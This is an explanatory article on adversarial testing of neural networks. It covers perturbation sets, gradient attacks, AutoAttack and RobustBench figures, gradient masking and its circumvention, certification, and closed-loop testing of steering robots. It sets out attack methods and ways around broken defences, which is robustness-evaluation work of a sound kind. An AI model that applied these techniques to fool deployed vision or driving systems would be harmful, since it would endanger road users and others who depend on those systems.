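# Adversarial test generation for neural networks, and why testing autonomous mobile robots is different

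## Adversarial perturbations, robustness and the control loop

A deep neural network is a function $f$ with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that training sets from examples. For an image classifier, the input $x$ is a list of pixel values and the output $f(x)$ is a label such as "panda". For the networks that drive some cars and small robots, the input is a camera frame and the output is a steering angle or a speed. Adversarial test generation searches for small changes to $x$ that make $f$ give a wrong output, and uses the results to estimate how robust the network is. Researchers developed it mostly on image classifiers, which process each picture separately. It is more complicated for mobile robots, because a robot's output moves its camera and so affects the next input.

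The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to look for the smallest change that would produce a different label. For every network and sample they tried, they found such a change that was hard to see. Random noise did far less damage. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, to handwritten digits, the digits were hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly. Optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

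### What counts as a small change, and what counts as wrong

A perturbation is a change that a tester makes to a network's input, or to an object in view of its sensors. The perturbation set contains all the changes the test permits, commonly every change of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel. An adversarial example is an input that has been changed in a permitted way and for which the network's output is wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states the underlying assumption that a small enough change does not alter the true answer, so the network's answer should not change either.

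Per-pixel limits match human perception poorly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but, for most pictures, is a large change by any of the usual measures. A test with a tight per-pixel limit therefore leaves out many changes that nobody would notice. Carlini and colleagues concede that such sets of allowed changes are "highly limited", but defend them by arguing that a network that fails on them will almost certainly fail under more realistic changes too. However, a network can pass the per-pixel test and still fail on a shifted picture.

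Someone also has to decide what "wrong" means, and the rule that does so is the oracle. For a classifier it is usually a label that a person assigned. Steering is less tidy, since several angles may be perfectly good on the same stretch of road. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, describe two ways of judging a steering network. One compares its angle on each recorded frame with the angle a human driver chose, or with one that a simulator computed from the road's shape. The other lets the network drive and watches for a violated safety requirement. A wrong output of the network alone is a component-level error; a violated requirement of the whole robot, such as a collision or leaving the track, is a system-level failure. (Some oracles of the second kind return a requirement margin, a number for how far the run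 stayed from a violation, in place of a yes or no.)

### Robustness as a distance

With a set and an oracle in hand, a natural measure of the robustness of $f$ at an input $x$ is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the output wrong:

$$\Delta(x) = \min \{\, \|r\| : f(x + r) \text{ is wrong} \,\}$$

Here $\|r\|$ is the size of $r$ under whatever measure the tester has picked. Many papers replace "is wrong" in this formula with "differs from $f(x)$". *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) notes that this version works on unlabelled data. However, under this version a network counts as robust at an image it misclassifies if it gives the same wrong answer when the image is perturbed slightly.

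Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs, weights $(3, 4)$ and offset $-5$. Its score is $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$. A positive score means one label and a negative score means the other, so the boundary is the line where the score is zero. At $x = (3, 1)$, where the correct label is the positive one, the score is $9 + 4 - 5 = 8$.

The shortest path to the boundary in Euclidean distance points directly opposite to the weight vector, and its length is the score divided by the length of that vector. The weight vector has length $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, so the distance is $8/5 = 1.6$. The change is $(-0.96, -1.28)$, which moves the input to $(2.04, -0.28)$, where the score is zero.

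Now suppose instead that each coordinate may change by the same maximum amount. The most damaging perturbation changes both coordinates by that amount, each in the direction that lowers the score. Changing both by one unit lowers the score by $3 + 4 = 7$, so the boundary is $8/7$ away, about 1.14. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives both formulas for the general case. Because these formulas only bring a point to the boundary, the method lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to cross it.

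The 1.14 and the 1.6 are different measurements of the same classifier at the same point, so the smaller number does not mean the classifier is weaker. A robustness figure is therefore close to meaningless without its perturbation set. The first perturbation moves one coordinate by 1.28, more than the per-coordinate limit of 1.14 allows, and the second has a Euclidean length of about 1.62, slightly more than the 1.6 needed.

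A change of 1.14 is easy to notice in a model with two inputs, but images have thousands of inputs, so a much smaller change to each one can have the same effect. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observe that if a linear model has $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, then moving every input by $\epsilon$ in its worst direction shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. With 10,000 pixels and weights of average size 1, moving each pixel by 0.0008 reduces a score of 8 to zero. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its positive and negative effects on the score mostly cancel.

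Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that deep networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly and found significant non-linear behaviour even within a small distance of an input, with more of it in the adversarial direction than in random ones. The arithmetic is correct for linear models, but this finding makes it a doubtful explanation of why deep networks are vulnerable.

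For a deep network there is no general formula for $\Delta(x)$ either. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) describes computing it exactly as NP-hard for ReLU networks, a common type built from linear pieces, which means that no known method solves the problem efficiently in every case. Testers therefore use the smallest perturbation they can find. A smaller one may exist, so the distance they report can overstate the network's robustness but not understate it. Other testers fix a maximum size and search for the worst perturbation within it. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) formally defines both approaches. The second leads to robust accuracy, the share of test inputs a network gets right under every allowed perturbation.

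### Searching with and without the gradients

Search methods differ in how much they use of the network's interior. A white-box search has the network's weights and can compute gradients, which tell it how fast the error would rise if each pixel got slightly brighter or darker. The simplest such method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step:

$$r = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

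$J$ is the error that training is meant to reduce, $y$ is the correct answer, and $\nabla_x J$ contains one gradient per pixel. The method keeps only the sign of each gradient and moves every pixel by the full allowance, as in the $8/7$ calculation above. For a linear two-class model it is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s; it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered by 0.25 per pixel. On deep networks one step is a crude approximation, and better methods take many steps, recomputing the gradients after each.

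A black-box search uses only the network's outputs. It proposes a change to the input, runs the network, and uses the result to choose the next change. The tester may see a probability for every label or just the winning label, and may have a limited number of queries. According to von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum (2023), in *DeepManeuver*, black-box vehicle testing typically changes the traffic, pedestrians, road layout or weather rather than individual pixels, and then judges the car's resulting behaviour. In their view, typical white-box methods analyse the network but ignore how the car's situation changes, while black-box methods follow the car but have little hope of finding an effective pattern among all the possible arrangements of pixels.

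### What changes when the output moves the robot

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) describes a camera-guided robot as a loop in which the network turns an image into a command, the command changes the robot's physical state, and the new state determines the next image. Three equations can express this loop.

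$$o_t = h(s_t, e)$$
$$u_t = f(o_t)$$
$$s_{t+1} = g(s_t, \mathrm{limit}(u_t))$$

The system state $s_t$ covers the robot's position, heading, speed, actuator settings and any internal memory at time $t$. The environment $e$ is the road, the signs, the light and so on. The function $h$ stands for the sensor, which produces the reading $o_t$. The network $f$ turns that reading into a command $u_t$. The robot then carries out as much of the command as its hardware and safety limits permit, and $g$, the physics, gives the next state. Putting the equations together gives the next reading:

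$$o_{t+1} = h\big(g(s_t, \mathrm{limit}(f(o_t))),\, e\big)$$

In a control loop, the network $f$'s next input depends on its previous outputs, whereas in a fixed test set, image 51 is the same regardless of the network's output for image 50.

Testing on the folder is open-loop, or offline, testing, because the inputs are fixed or recorded and the outputs don't affect later inputs. In closed-loop, or online, testing, the outputs move the robot and so determine what it receives next. Most closed-loop tests run in simulation because crashing a real car is expensive. The platform in *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) is a recent example. A traffic simulator supplies the situation, the driving model receives generated camera images of it and plans a path, and the simulator moves the car along that path before the next round.

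A made-up robot shows how much the results of the two kinds of test can differ. Its state is a single number, the distance in metres from the centre of its lane. On each step, the network commands a sideways move of minus half that distance, and the hardware caps any move at 0.2 m. Beyond 0.25 m from the centre, the network has no training data and outputs zero.

If a tester perturbs one frame so that the output is wrong by 1 m, the cap limits the move to 0.2 m. Over the next steps the offset shrinks to 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 m, and the robot is back in its lane. If the tester instead perturbs every frame so that each output is off by only 0.15 m, the offset grows to 0.15, 0.225 and then 0.2625 m, which is past the edge of the training data. The network then stops correcting, and the robot drifts another 0.15 m per step until it leaves the road. Ranking the two perturbations by their largest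 output error would therefore put the harmless one first.

Sohail and colleagues warn that a large change in the controller's output does not necessarily make the robot fail, while a series of small deviations may add up to unsafe behaviour. *KG-ASG* (2026), on generating dangerous traffic scenarios, points out that attack rates from open-loop tests give a biased picture of closed-loop scenarios, because a reactive controller can brake, steer away or replan.

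*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyses how errors accumulate when a robot learns by imitating an expert. The learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ (here an error rate, not a perturbation size) in the situations the expert meets. If errors did not affect later situations, a run of $T$ steps would contain $T\epsilon$ errors on average. When one error can lead to situations the expert never demonstrated, the expected number can reach the order of $T^2\epsilon$. For an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, these figures are 0.1 and 10. Quadratic growth is the worst case, but the paper cites problems that attain it. Growth stays linear if the learner's error rate is also low in the situations its own actions lead to, and if expert control could undo a mistake within a few steps. The analysis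 involves no adversary, but a perturbation that pushes a robot into unfamiliar states can make errors compound in the same way.

Two features of the loop therefore affect whether a perturbation that fools the network also makes the robot fail. The first is that the system state determines how much of an error takes effect. According to Von Stein and colleagues, a single bad steering output rarely causes a sustained swerve because the car restricts how far its steering angle can change, and because dozens more images arrive every second, so later outputs overwrite the mistake. This weakening, called attenuation, can also come from elsewhere in the system, such as a tracking filter that discounts a detection lasting only one frame.

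The other feature is spatiotemporal dependence. Successive camera frames are ordered, overlapping views of one place, so a pattern on a roadside object appears in many of them, larger and at a different angle each time. To produce a lasting deviation, the pattern has to shift the output consistently across those views. It also changes which views come next by changing the car's path. Von Stein and colleagues found that a pattern optimised on images from the car's normal path loses its effect as the car leaves that path, because testers have no images from the new positions.

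In *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues (2018) use the standard definition of robustness, the degree to which a system can function correctly under invalid inputs or stressful conditions. Earlier tools tested this by calling one function at a time with bad values. That worked poorly on robots, because their software needs a long set-up before it responds and constant feedback afterwards. Their tool instead alters individual fields in the messages of a running robot and leaves the rest unchanged, so the control loop stays closed. It checks for broken safety rules as well as software crashes, since a vehicle that exceeds its speed limit near people can do more harm than one whose program stops.

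### Testing for robustness and attacking for harm

A tester need not assume an attacker, even though most of this vocabulary comes from computer security. Carlini and colleagues list defence against real attackers as one reason for the work and measuring worst-case behaviour as another. Their example is a system that fails once in a billion runs. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, while a search aimed at failure might find it quickly. They argue that if a powerful adversary cannot make the system misbehave, that is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness will not either. This evidence is only as strong as the search, and it covers only the perturbations the search could use.

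A successful search proves that a failure exists within the set but doesn't show how often similar failures would occur on a road. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling seldom hits, so such failures could well be extremely rare.

How likely an attack is depends on the attacker's motive and how hard the attack is. Gilmer and colleagues consider the often-cited case of someone altering a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Designing a subtle pattern takes expertise and may not work on the actual car, whereas knocking the sign over takes no skill or knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Carlini and colleagues also doubt that anyone has much financial reason to harm self-driving cars. But wind can knock signs over too, and the car has to cope with a missing sign whatever the cause. A test engineer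 can use the same gradient search as an attacker, but an engineer who reports a failure still has to say where such a perturbation would come from and how likely it is.

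## An image classifier: how attacks are turned into a robustness estimate

Image classifiers are the easiest networks to test for robustness, because each input is independent of the others. A tester can search for a perturbation of each image separately and count how many images the network still classifies correctly. Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, 10,000 of them for testing, in ten categories such as "cat", "ship" and "truck". In this section, robustness means the robustness of the network alone.

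The usual perturbation set on CIFAR-10 contains every change of at most 8/255 to each colour value, where 255 is the top of the brightness scale. An image has 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 pixels with three values each), and each can take up to 17 whole-number levels within the limit, which gives up to about $10^{3780}$ permitted versions of one picture. That is too many to test, so the robustness estimate depends on how good the search is.

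### One step, then many

The one-step search from the previous section is the fast gradient sign method. One backward pass through the layers gives the gradients for all 3,072 values. After moving each value by $\epsilon$, the tester clips any that have left the brightness scale and runs the network again to see whether the label has changed. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 0.1$. Their network mislabelled 87.15% of the perturbed images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. (They had rescaled the pixel values first, so their 0.1 is not directly comparable with 8/255, which is about 0.03.)

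A gradient only describes the slope at the starting point. If the error rises over the first few brightness levels and then falls, a single jump of eight levels can overshoot the peak and land where the network is right again. Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^{(k)}, y))\big)$$

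Here $k$ counts the steps and $\eta$ is the step size. $P$ is the projection, which moves any value outside the perturbation set to the nearest permitted value. With an allowance of 8 and a step of 3, a colour value of 100 whose gradient stays positive goes to 103, then 106, then 109, which the projection brings back to 108. If the gradient turns negative after the second step, the value returns to 103. The one-step method cannot produce 103, because it can only move the value to 92 or 108. A value that starts at 250 cannot rise above 255, the maximum for a colour value.

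The search can start from the original image or from a random point in the perturbation set. Testers often run it from several random points, in case one of them leads nowhere. (Despite the word "descent", the method climbs, because it is trying to increase the error.)

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made this kind of search part of training. In adversarial training, each step perturbs the images to fool the current network, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the perturbed images. The paper justifies this with Danskin's theorem, which guarantees that, for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case error. In practice the search may not find the worst perturbation, so the guarantee is approximate at best, though the training error fell steadily in the paper's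 experiments.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

With projected gradient descent, the tester must choose the step size, the number of steps and the error measure. A bad choice weakens the search and makes the network look more robust than it is. This is a concern because the tester is usually the person who built the defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, set out to remove these choices.

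Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of $2\epsilon$ and checks progress at fixed checkpoints. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the error, or the highest error found has stopped rising, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image found. It therefore searches widely at first and later refines the best image. The only free setting is the total number of steps.

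They also changed what the search maximises. Most testers used cross-entropy, the standard training error for classifiers, which depends on the probability the network gives to the correct label. Croce and Hein's alternative works on the scores that the network computes before turning them into probabilities:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct label scores 6 and the other two score 4 and 1, the value is $-2/5 = -0.4$. It is positive only when a wrong label has the highest score. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the value at $-0.4$, which matters below.

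On 43 networks trained to resist per-pixel perturbations, changing the objective lowered average robust accuracy more than changing the step size did. The best fixed-step search using cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. The automatic step sizes alone reduced this to 54.00%, the new objective alone to 50.47%, and both together to 48.53%.

AutoAttack is a fixed ensemble of four searches, two of them versions of Auto-PGD. The last column of the table gives each search's worst result in Croce and Hein's main experiment, which is the largest amount by which its robust accuracy exceeded that of the best single search on the same network.

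| Search | How it works | Uses gradients | Worst failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Raises the error on the correct label | Yes | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD with the new objective | Aims at nine likely wrong labels, one at a time | Yes | Under 12 points |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label | Yes | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries | No | 70 points |

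Three of the four attacks can fail almost completely on some network, so AutoAttack runs all four and counts an image as broken if any of them breaks it. Croce and Hein ran it with the same settings on 49 published networks and found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining network, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used a search with 180 restarts that needed far more computation.

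RobustBench is a public benchmark that ranks classifiers using AutoAttack. In April 2026, the top network on its CIFAR-10 list for perturbations of up to 8/255 classified 93.68% of the unmodified images correctly, and 73.71% under attack. Its developers had trained it with an extra 300 million synthetic images. An ordinary network on the same list scored 94.78% on the unmodified images and 0% under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), from June, lists the same top network, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), from September, still describes AutoAttack as the benchmark's standard tool. In late 2020, the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench was 65.87%, less than eight points below the April 2026 figure.

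The 73.71% applies only to changes of up to 8/255. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives AutoAttack results for several maximum change sizes, using smaller networks trained with projected gradient descent. Their robust accuracy fell from 46.95% at 8/255 to 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, which is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten categories.

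Robust training also lowers accuracy on unmodified images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks from the ranking with ordinary networks. The robust networks averaged 87.49% accuracy on unmodified images. Those that could be matched with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design were, on average, 7.59 percentage points less accurate than their match. For a robot that rarely or never encounters an adversarial perturbation, robust training could easily do more harm than good.

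Bunzel names a different network, MeanSparse, as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench ranks it second because a search adapted to that network lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

### What a search proves

A successful search produces a counterexample, a perturbed image that the network mislabels. Anyone can confirm the error by running the network on that image, however the tester found it. If a search fails, perturbations it didn't try may still cause errors. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better search can only lower the measured value.

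A robustness estimate can fall a long way when other attacks are tried. For k-winners-take-all, a CIFAR-10 defence, the original paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and RobustBench now lists 7.40%, after someone ran Square Attack with 30 restarts. In Croce and Hein's test, FAB alone produced no adversarial examples for this network, so a tester who relied on it would have reported a robust accuracy of 79.28%, the same as the ordinary accuracy.

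A lower bound needs a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no perturbation in the set changes the network's label for a given image. For a linear classifier, the proof is short. In the two-input example from the previous section, changing each input by at most 1 lowers the score of 8 by at most 7, so the score stays positive and the label can't change. For a deep network, a common approach is to compute the range of values each layer could produce, using the ranges from the layer before. These ranges must include every possible value and are usually wider than the real ones, so an image without a certificate may still be robust.

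Suppose a tester has 1,000 images and the network classifies 900 of them correctly. The other 100 count as failures already, since making no change at all is a permitted perturbation. Attacks break 350 of the 900, which leaves 550. A certificate covers 400 of those. The true robust accuracy then lies between the certified share and the share that survived:

$$\frac{400}{1000} \le \text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{900 - 350}{1000}$$

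Robust accuracy is therefore between 40% and 55%. The 150 images in between are undecided because no attack has succeeded on them and they haven't been proved safe. More searching can only lower the upper bound, and better proofs can only raise the lower one. The attack success rate is 350 out of 900, or about 39%, because it excludes the images the network had already got wrong. Papers that report attack success therefore divide by a different total from papers that report robust accuracy, which is calculated over all 1,000 images.

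These bounds apply to the 1,000 test images. Extending them to new images adds sampling error, which is easy to estimate here because the images are independent. For a share of 55%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points.

The two bounds can come very close for a network trained with certification in mind. RobustBench lists one with a certified robust accuracy of 32.24% and an attacked accuracy of 32.64%, which leaves only 40 of the 10,000 test images undecided. But this network classifies just 44.73% of the unmodified images correctly, less than half the top-ranked network's accuracy on them. The ranking has no certified figure for the top network, so its attacked accuracy of 73.71% is an upper bound without a corresponding lower bound.

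The loss of accuracy is smaller on easier images. Croce and Hein mention a network that classifies 98.38% of handwritten digits correctly and has a certified robust accuracy of 93.32% for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. AutoAttack's estimate for the same network is 93.96%. Larger networks can use another approach, randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a guarantee from the votes. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), this takes a lot of computation, and the perturbations it can certify against are typically smaller than those a person would fail to notice.

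### Gradient masking and broken defences

For several years, researchers believed defences were strong when the searches used to test them were too weak to find adversarial examples. The main cause of this mistake was gradient masking, in which a network still has adversarial examples but its gradients no longer help a search find them.

Masking can happen by accident. The cross-entropy gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual scores, and the weights depend on how far each probability is from its ideal value. When the network gives the correct label a probability close to 1, all the weights are close to zero. For example, if there are only two labels and the correct one's score is 2 points higher, the other label's probability is about 12%, which is enough for a useful gradient. Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change the predicted label for any image, so the network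 is exactly as robust as before. But the difference is now 200 points, and the other label's probability is about $10^{-87}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then zero, so a search that follows it doesn't move.

Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 network that classifies 81.30% of unmodified images correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, so it seemed almost immune, but the full ensemble lowered it to 40.22%. In a separate experiment, they divided the network's scores by a constant, which doesn't change any of its labels, and plain projected gradient descent started working again. Their own objective avoids the problem because rescaling the scores doesn't affect it.

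Other defences mask gradients by design. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three mechanisms. Some defences shatter the gradient with an operation that has no usable derivative, such as rounding the pixels. Some add randomness, so the gradient differs on every run. Others pass the image through many rounds of computation, so the gradient vanishes or explodes during backpropagation.

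*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) presented a way around each of these and tested them on nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a major conference. Seven were defeated. The workarounds are simple once the tester knows which mechanism is involved. If the defence uses rounding, the tester replaces it with a smooth function when computing the gradient. If the defence is randomised, the tester averages the gradient over many runs. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step against a randomised defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.8%, and measured 26.3%.

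An adaptive attack is a search designed around a particular defence. After 2018, most authors knew they had to try one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, even though each defence's authors had already attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need tuning to the specific defence.

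This is hard to reconcile with AutoAttack, which came out within weeks of that paper and involves no tuning. Croce and Hein claim only that it should be the minimum test for a new defence. RobustBench argues that a standard test can be accurate if the ranking restricts which kinds of network it accepts, and it adds the results of adaptive attacks when people submit them. Those results can still differ substantially from AutoAttack's. One network near the top scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% under perturbations generated on the related network it was built from. Tramèr and colleagues seem to be right that a fixed test will miss some weaknesses. For networks that use plain adversarial training, though, the AutoAttack figure and the best known figure on the list are usually identical or within a tenth of a point.

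There is also a cheap warning sign. A search with access to the gradients has strictly more information than one without, so it ought to do at least as well. On one network in Croce and Hein's experiments, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 89.48%, while Square Attack, which never looks at a gradient, left 35.82%. A gap in that direction means that the gradients are misleading. (With the new objective, Auto-PGD got the same network down to zero.)

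### CLEVER: estimating the distance without an attack

If attacks only give an upper bound and certificates are expensive, an obvious thought is to estimate the lower bound statistically. CLEVER, a score that researchers proposed in 2018, attempts this. It starts from a fact about slopes. Let $m$ be the lead of the correct label's score over its rival's, and let $L$ be the steepest slope of that lead anywhere in a region around the image. A perturbation has to bring the lead down to zero, and it can't do so faster than the steepest slope allows, so within that region:

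$$\Delta(x) \ge \frac{m}{L}$$

$\Delta(x)$ is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. In the linear example, the lead is 8 and the slope is 5 everywhere, which gives the correct Euclidean distance of 8/5 = 1.6. In a deep network, the slope varies and its maximum is unknown. CLEVER estimates the maximum by sampling gradients at many random points near the image, recording the largest slope in each batch, and fitting an extreme value distribution to these records.

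Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". If the samples miss a narrow steep region, the estimate of $L$ is too low and the estimated distance is too large. If the samples in the example had given a slope of 2 instead of 5, the score would have been 4, two and a half times the real safety margin. Gradient masking causes this error because it makes the slopes look small where the network is vulnerable. CLEVER therefore fails on the same networks that mislead gradient-based attacks, which are the networks where an independent check would be most useful.

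*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) is a reply from CLEVER's developers. They compute CLEVER from the network's raw scores rather than its probabilities, so the saturation that makes the probabilities insensitive doesn't affect it. They also sample gradients at many random points, and they think some of these probably lie outside any small region where the gradients are masked. They accept that layers without a derivative remain a concern, such as a defence that rounds each pixel to a few brightness levels. The output of such a network stays constant while a pixel moves within one level and jumps at the boundary, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

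The reply addresses some causes of masking but not the objection itself. "Likely to escape" a masked region is a reasonable claim for an estimate but not enough for a bound. CLEVER can still be useful for comparing similar networks, but its score can't replace the certificates for the 400 images in the example above.

### Worst case or probability

All of these figures, including CLEVER, concern the worst perturbation in the set. An image fails the test if one perturbation out of $10^{3780}$ fools the network, even if every other one is harmless. Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, measure something else, the probability that a random input violates a stated property. For a classifier and a single image $x$, this can be written as:

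$$p = \Pr_{r \sim D}\,[\,f(x + r) \text{ is wrong}\,]$$

$D$ is the distribution from which the random perturbation $r$ comes, and the tester has to choose it.

The two measures can give very different results. The linear model from the previous section has 10,000 inputs, weights that are all of size 1, and a score of 8. If each input can move up or down by 0.02, the worst-case changes all act together and shift the score by 200. That is 25 times the shift needed to flip the label, so the classifier fails the worst-case test by a wide margin. Random changes mostly cancel, and the resulting shift has a standard deviation of $0.02 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 2$. Flipping the label then takes a shift of four standard deviations in one direction, which happens about once in 30,000 tries, an error probability of 0.003%.

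Probabilities much smaller than this are hard to measure directly. If one perturbation in 100 million causes an error, a tester would need 100 million random draws on average to see it once. Webb and colleagues adapt a method called multi-level splitting, which *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes in general form. It breaks the rare event into a series of less rare ones. The tester draws random perturbations and keeps, say, the tenth that bring the network closest to an error. Small random changes to these produce a new batch that is at least as close, and the tester again keeps the closest tenth. The process repeats until the perturbations actually cause errors, and the probability of an error is the product of the shares at each level:

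$$p = P_1 \times P_2 \times \dots \times P_K$$

Multiplying the probabilities of eight levels, each one in ten, gives $10^{-8}$, but no level requires finding anything rarer than one case in ten. Researchers have since applied the method to whole simulated drives.

Once formal verification has found that a network is not robust at an image, it provides little further information. Webb and colleagues' method can still distinguish a network that fails on one perturbation in a hundred from one that fails on one in a billion, and it works on larger networks than verification could handle. However, it can't prove that a network has no errors. Any error the search finds is real, but if it finds none, the result is only a statistical estimate that errors are very rare.

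Worst-case robust accuracy measures whether any perturbation in the set can fool the network. It is the right measure when an attacker chooses the perturbation, or when an engineer wants a guarantee that doesn't depend on how often each perturbation occurs. The probability measures how often perturbations of a given kind will fool the network, which is closer to what someone with a noisy camera wants to know. *PRBench* (2025) is a standardised benchmark for probabilistic robustness, so networks can now be compared on it as they are on worst-case robustness in RobustBench.

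Good results under random noise do not carry over to adversarial attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise of up to 0.25 added to each pixel, then tested them on fast gradient sign attacks of the same size. The error rates were 86.2% and 90.4% for two types of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network with no special training. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

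The probability also depends heavily on $D$. Independent random changes to every pixel are easy to generate and tend to cancel out, but rain on a lens or a low sun changes large areas of the picture together, and those changes don't cancel in the same way. A tiny error probability under pixel noise is therefore little evidence that the classifier works in bad weather. To estimate that, the tester has to include bad weather in $D$.

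## Steering networks tested on still images

Around 2017, software engineers began to apply adversarial testing to networks that steer cars. Their tests were open-loop and used recorded frames, so robustness in this section again means the robustness of the network alone. Their main difficulty was the oracle, the means of deciding whether the network's output is correct.

Several steering angles may be acceptable for the same frame, so a human driver's recorded angle is not the only right answer. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) points out that fully specifying the acceptable angles would require recreating the driver's judgement.

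One way around this is differential testing, in which the tester gives the same input to several programs that should do the same job and looks for disagreement. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) calls it a pseudo-oracle, a stand-in for the missing reference answer. Metamorphic testing needs only one program. The tester runs it on related inputs, such as a frame with and without rain, and checks that the outputs are related as expected.

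### DeepXplore: searching for disagreement

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, use the differential approach. Their search starts from an image that all the networks assign to the same class $c$. It picks one network $j$ at random and changes the image $x$ to increase this quantity:

$$\Big(\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c]\Big) + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

$F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$. Maximizing the part in brackets keeps the other networks at $c$ and pushes network $j$ away from it. Suppose $\lambda_1$ is 1 and three networks give $c$ probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, where the third is network $j$. The part in brackets is then $0.9 + 0.8 - 0.7 = 1.0$. Lowering only the third probability to 0.2 raises the total to 1.5. The search follows the gradient upwards in many small steps until network $j$'s answer differs from the others'.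 The formula is written for classifiers. For steering, the paper's example of a disagreement is one car turning left where the others turn right.

The last term, $f_n(x)$, is the output of a neuron (one of the small computing units that make up a network) that no earlier test has activated. It is included to raise neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Pei and colleagues adapted this measure from code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. Code coverage is almost uninformative for a neural network because the network's behaviour comes from its weights. In their experiments, processing ten random images ran 100% of the code for every network but activated at most 3.9% of the neurons in the driving networks.

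Those driving networks were three variants of a design from the chip maker Nvidia, trained on recordings that the online school Udacity had released for a competition. Starting from 2,000 random frames, the search found between 1,720 and 1,930 inputs per network that caused a disagreement. Finding the first one took about half a second on a laptop.

The experiment allowed only uniform brightness changes, which shift every pixel by the same amount. The gradients were used only to choose between brighter and darker, so trying a range of brightness levels could probably have found many of the same images. The counts are therefore stronger evidence that the networks were fragile than that the search method was good.

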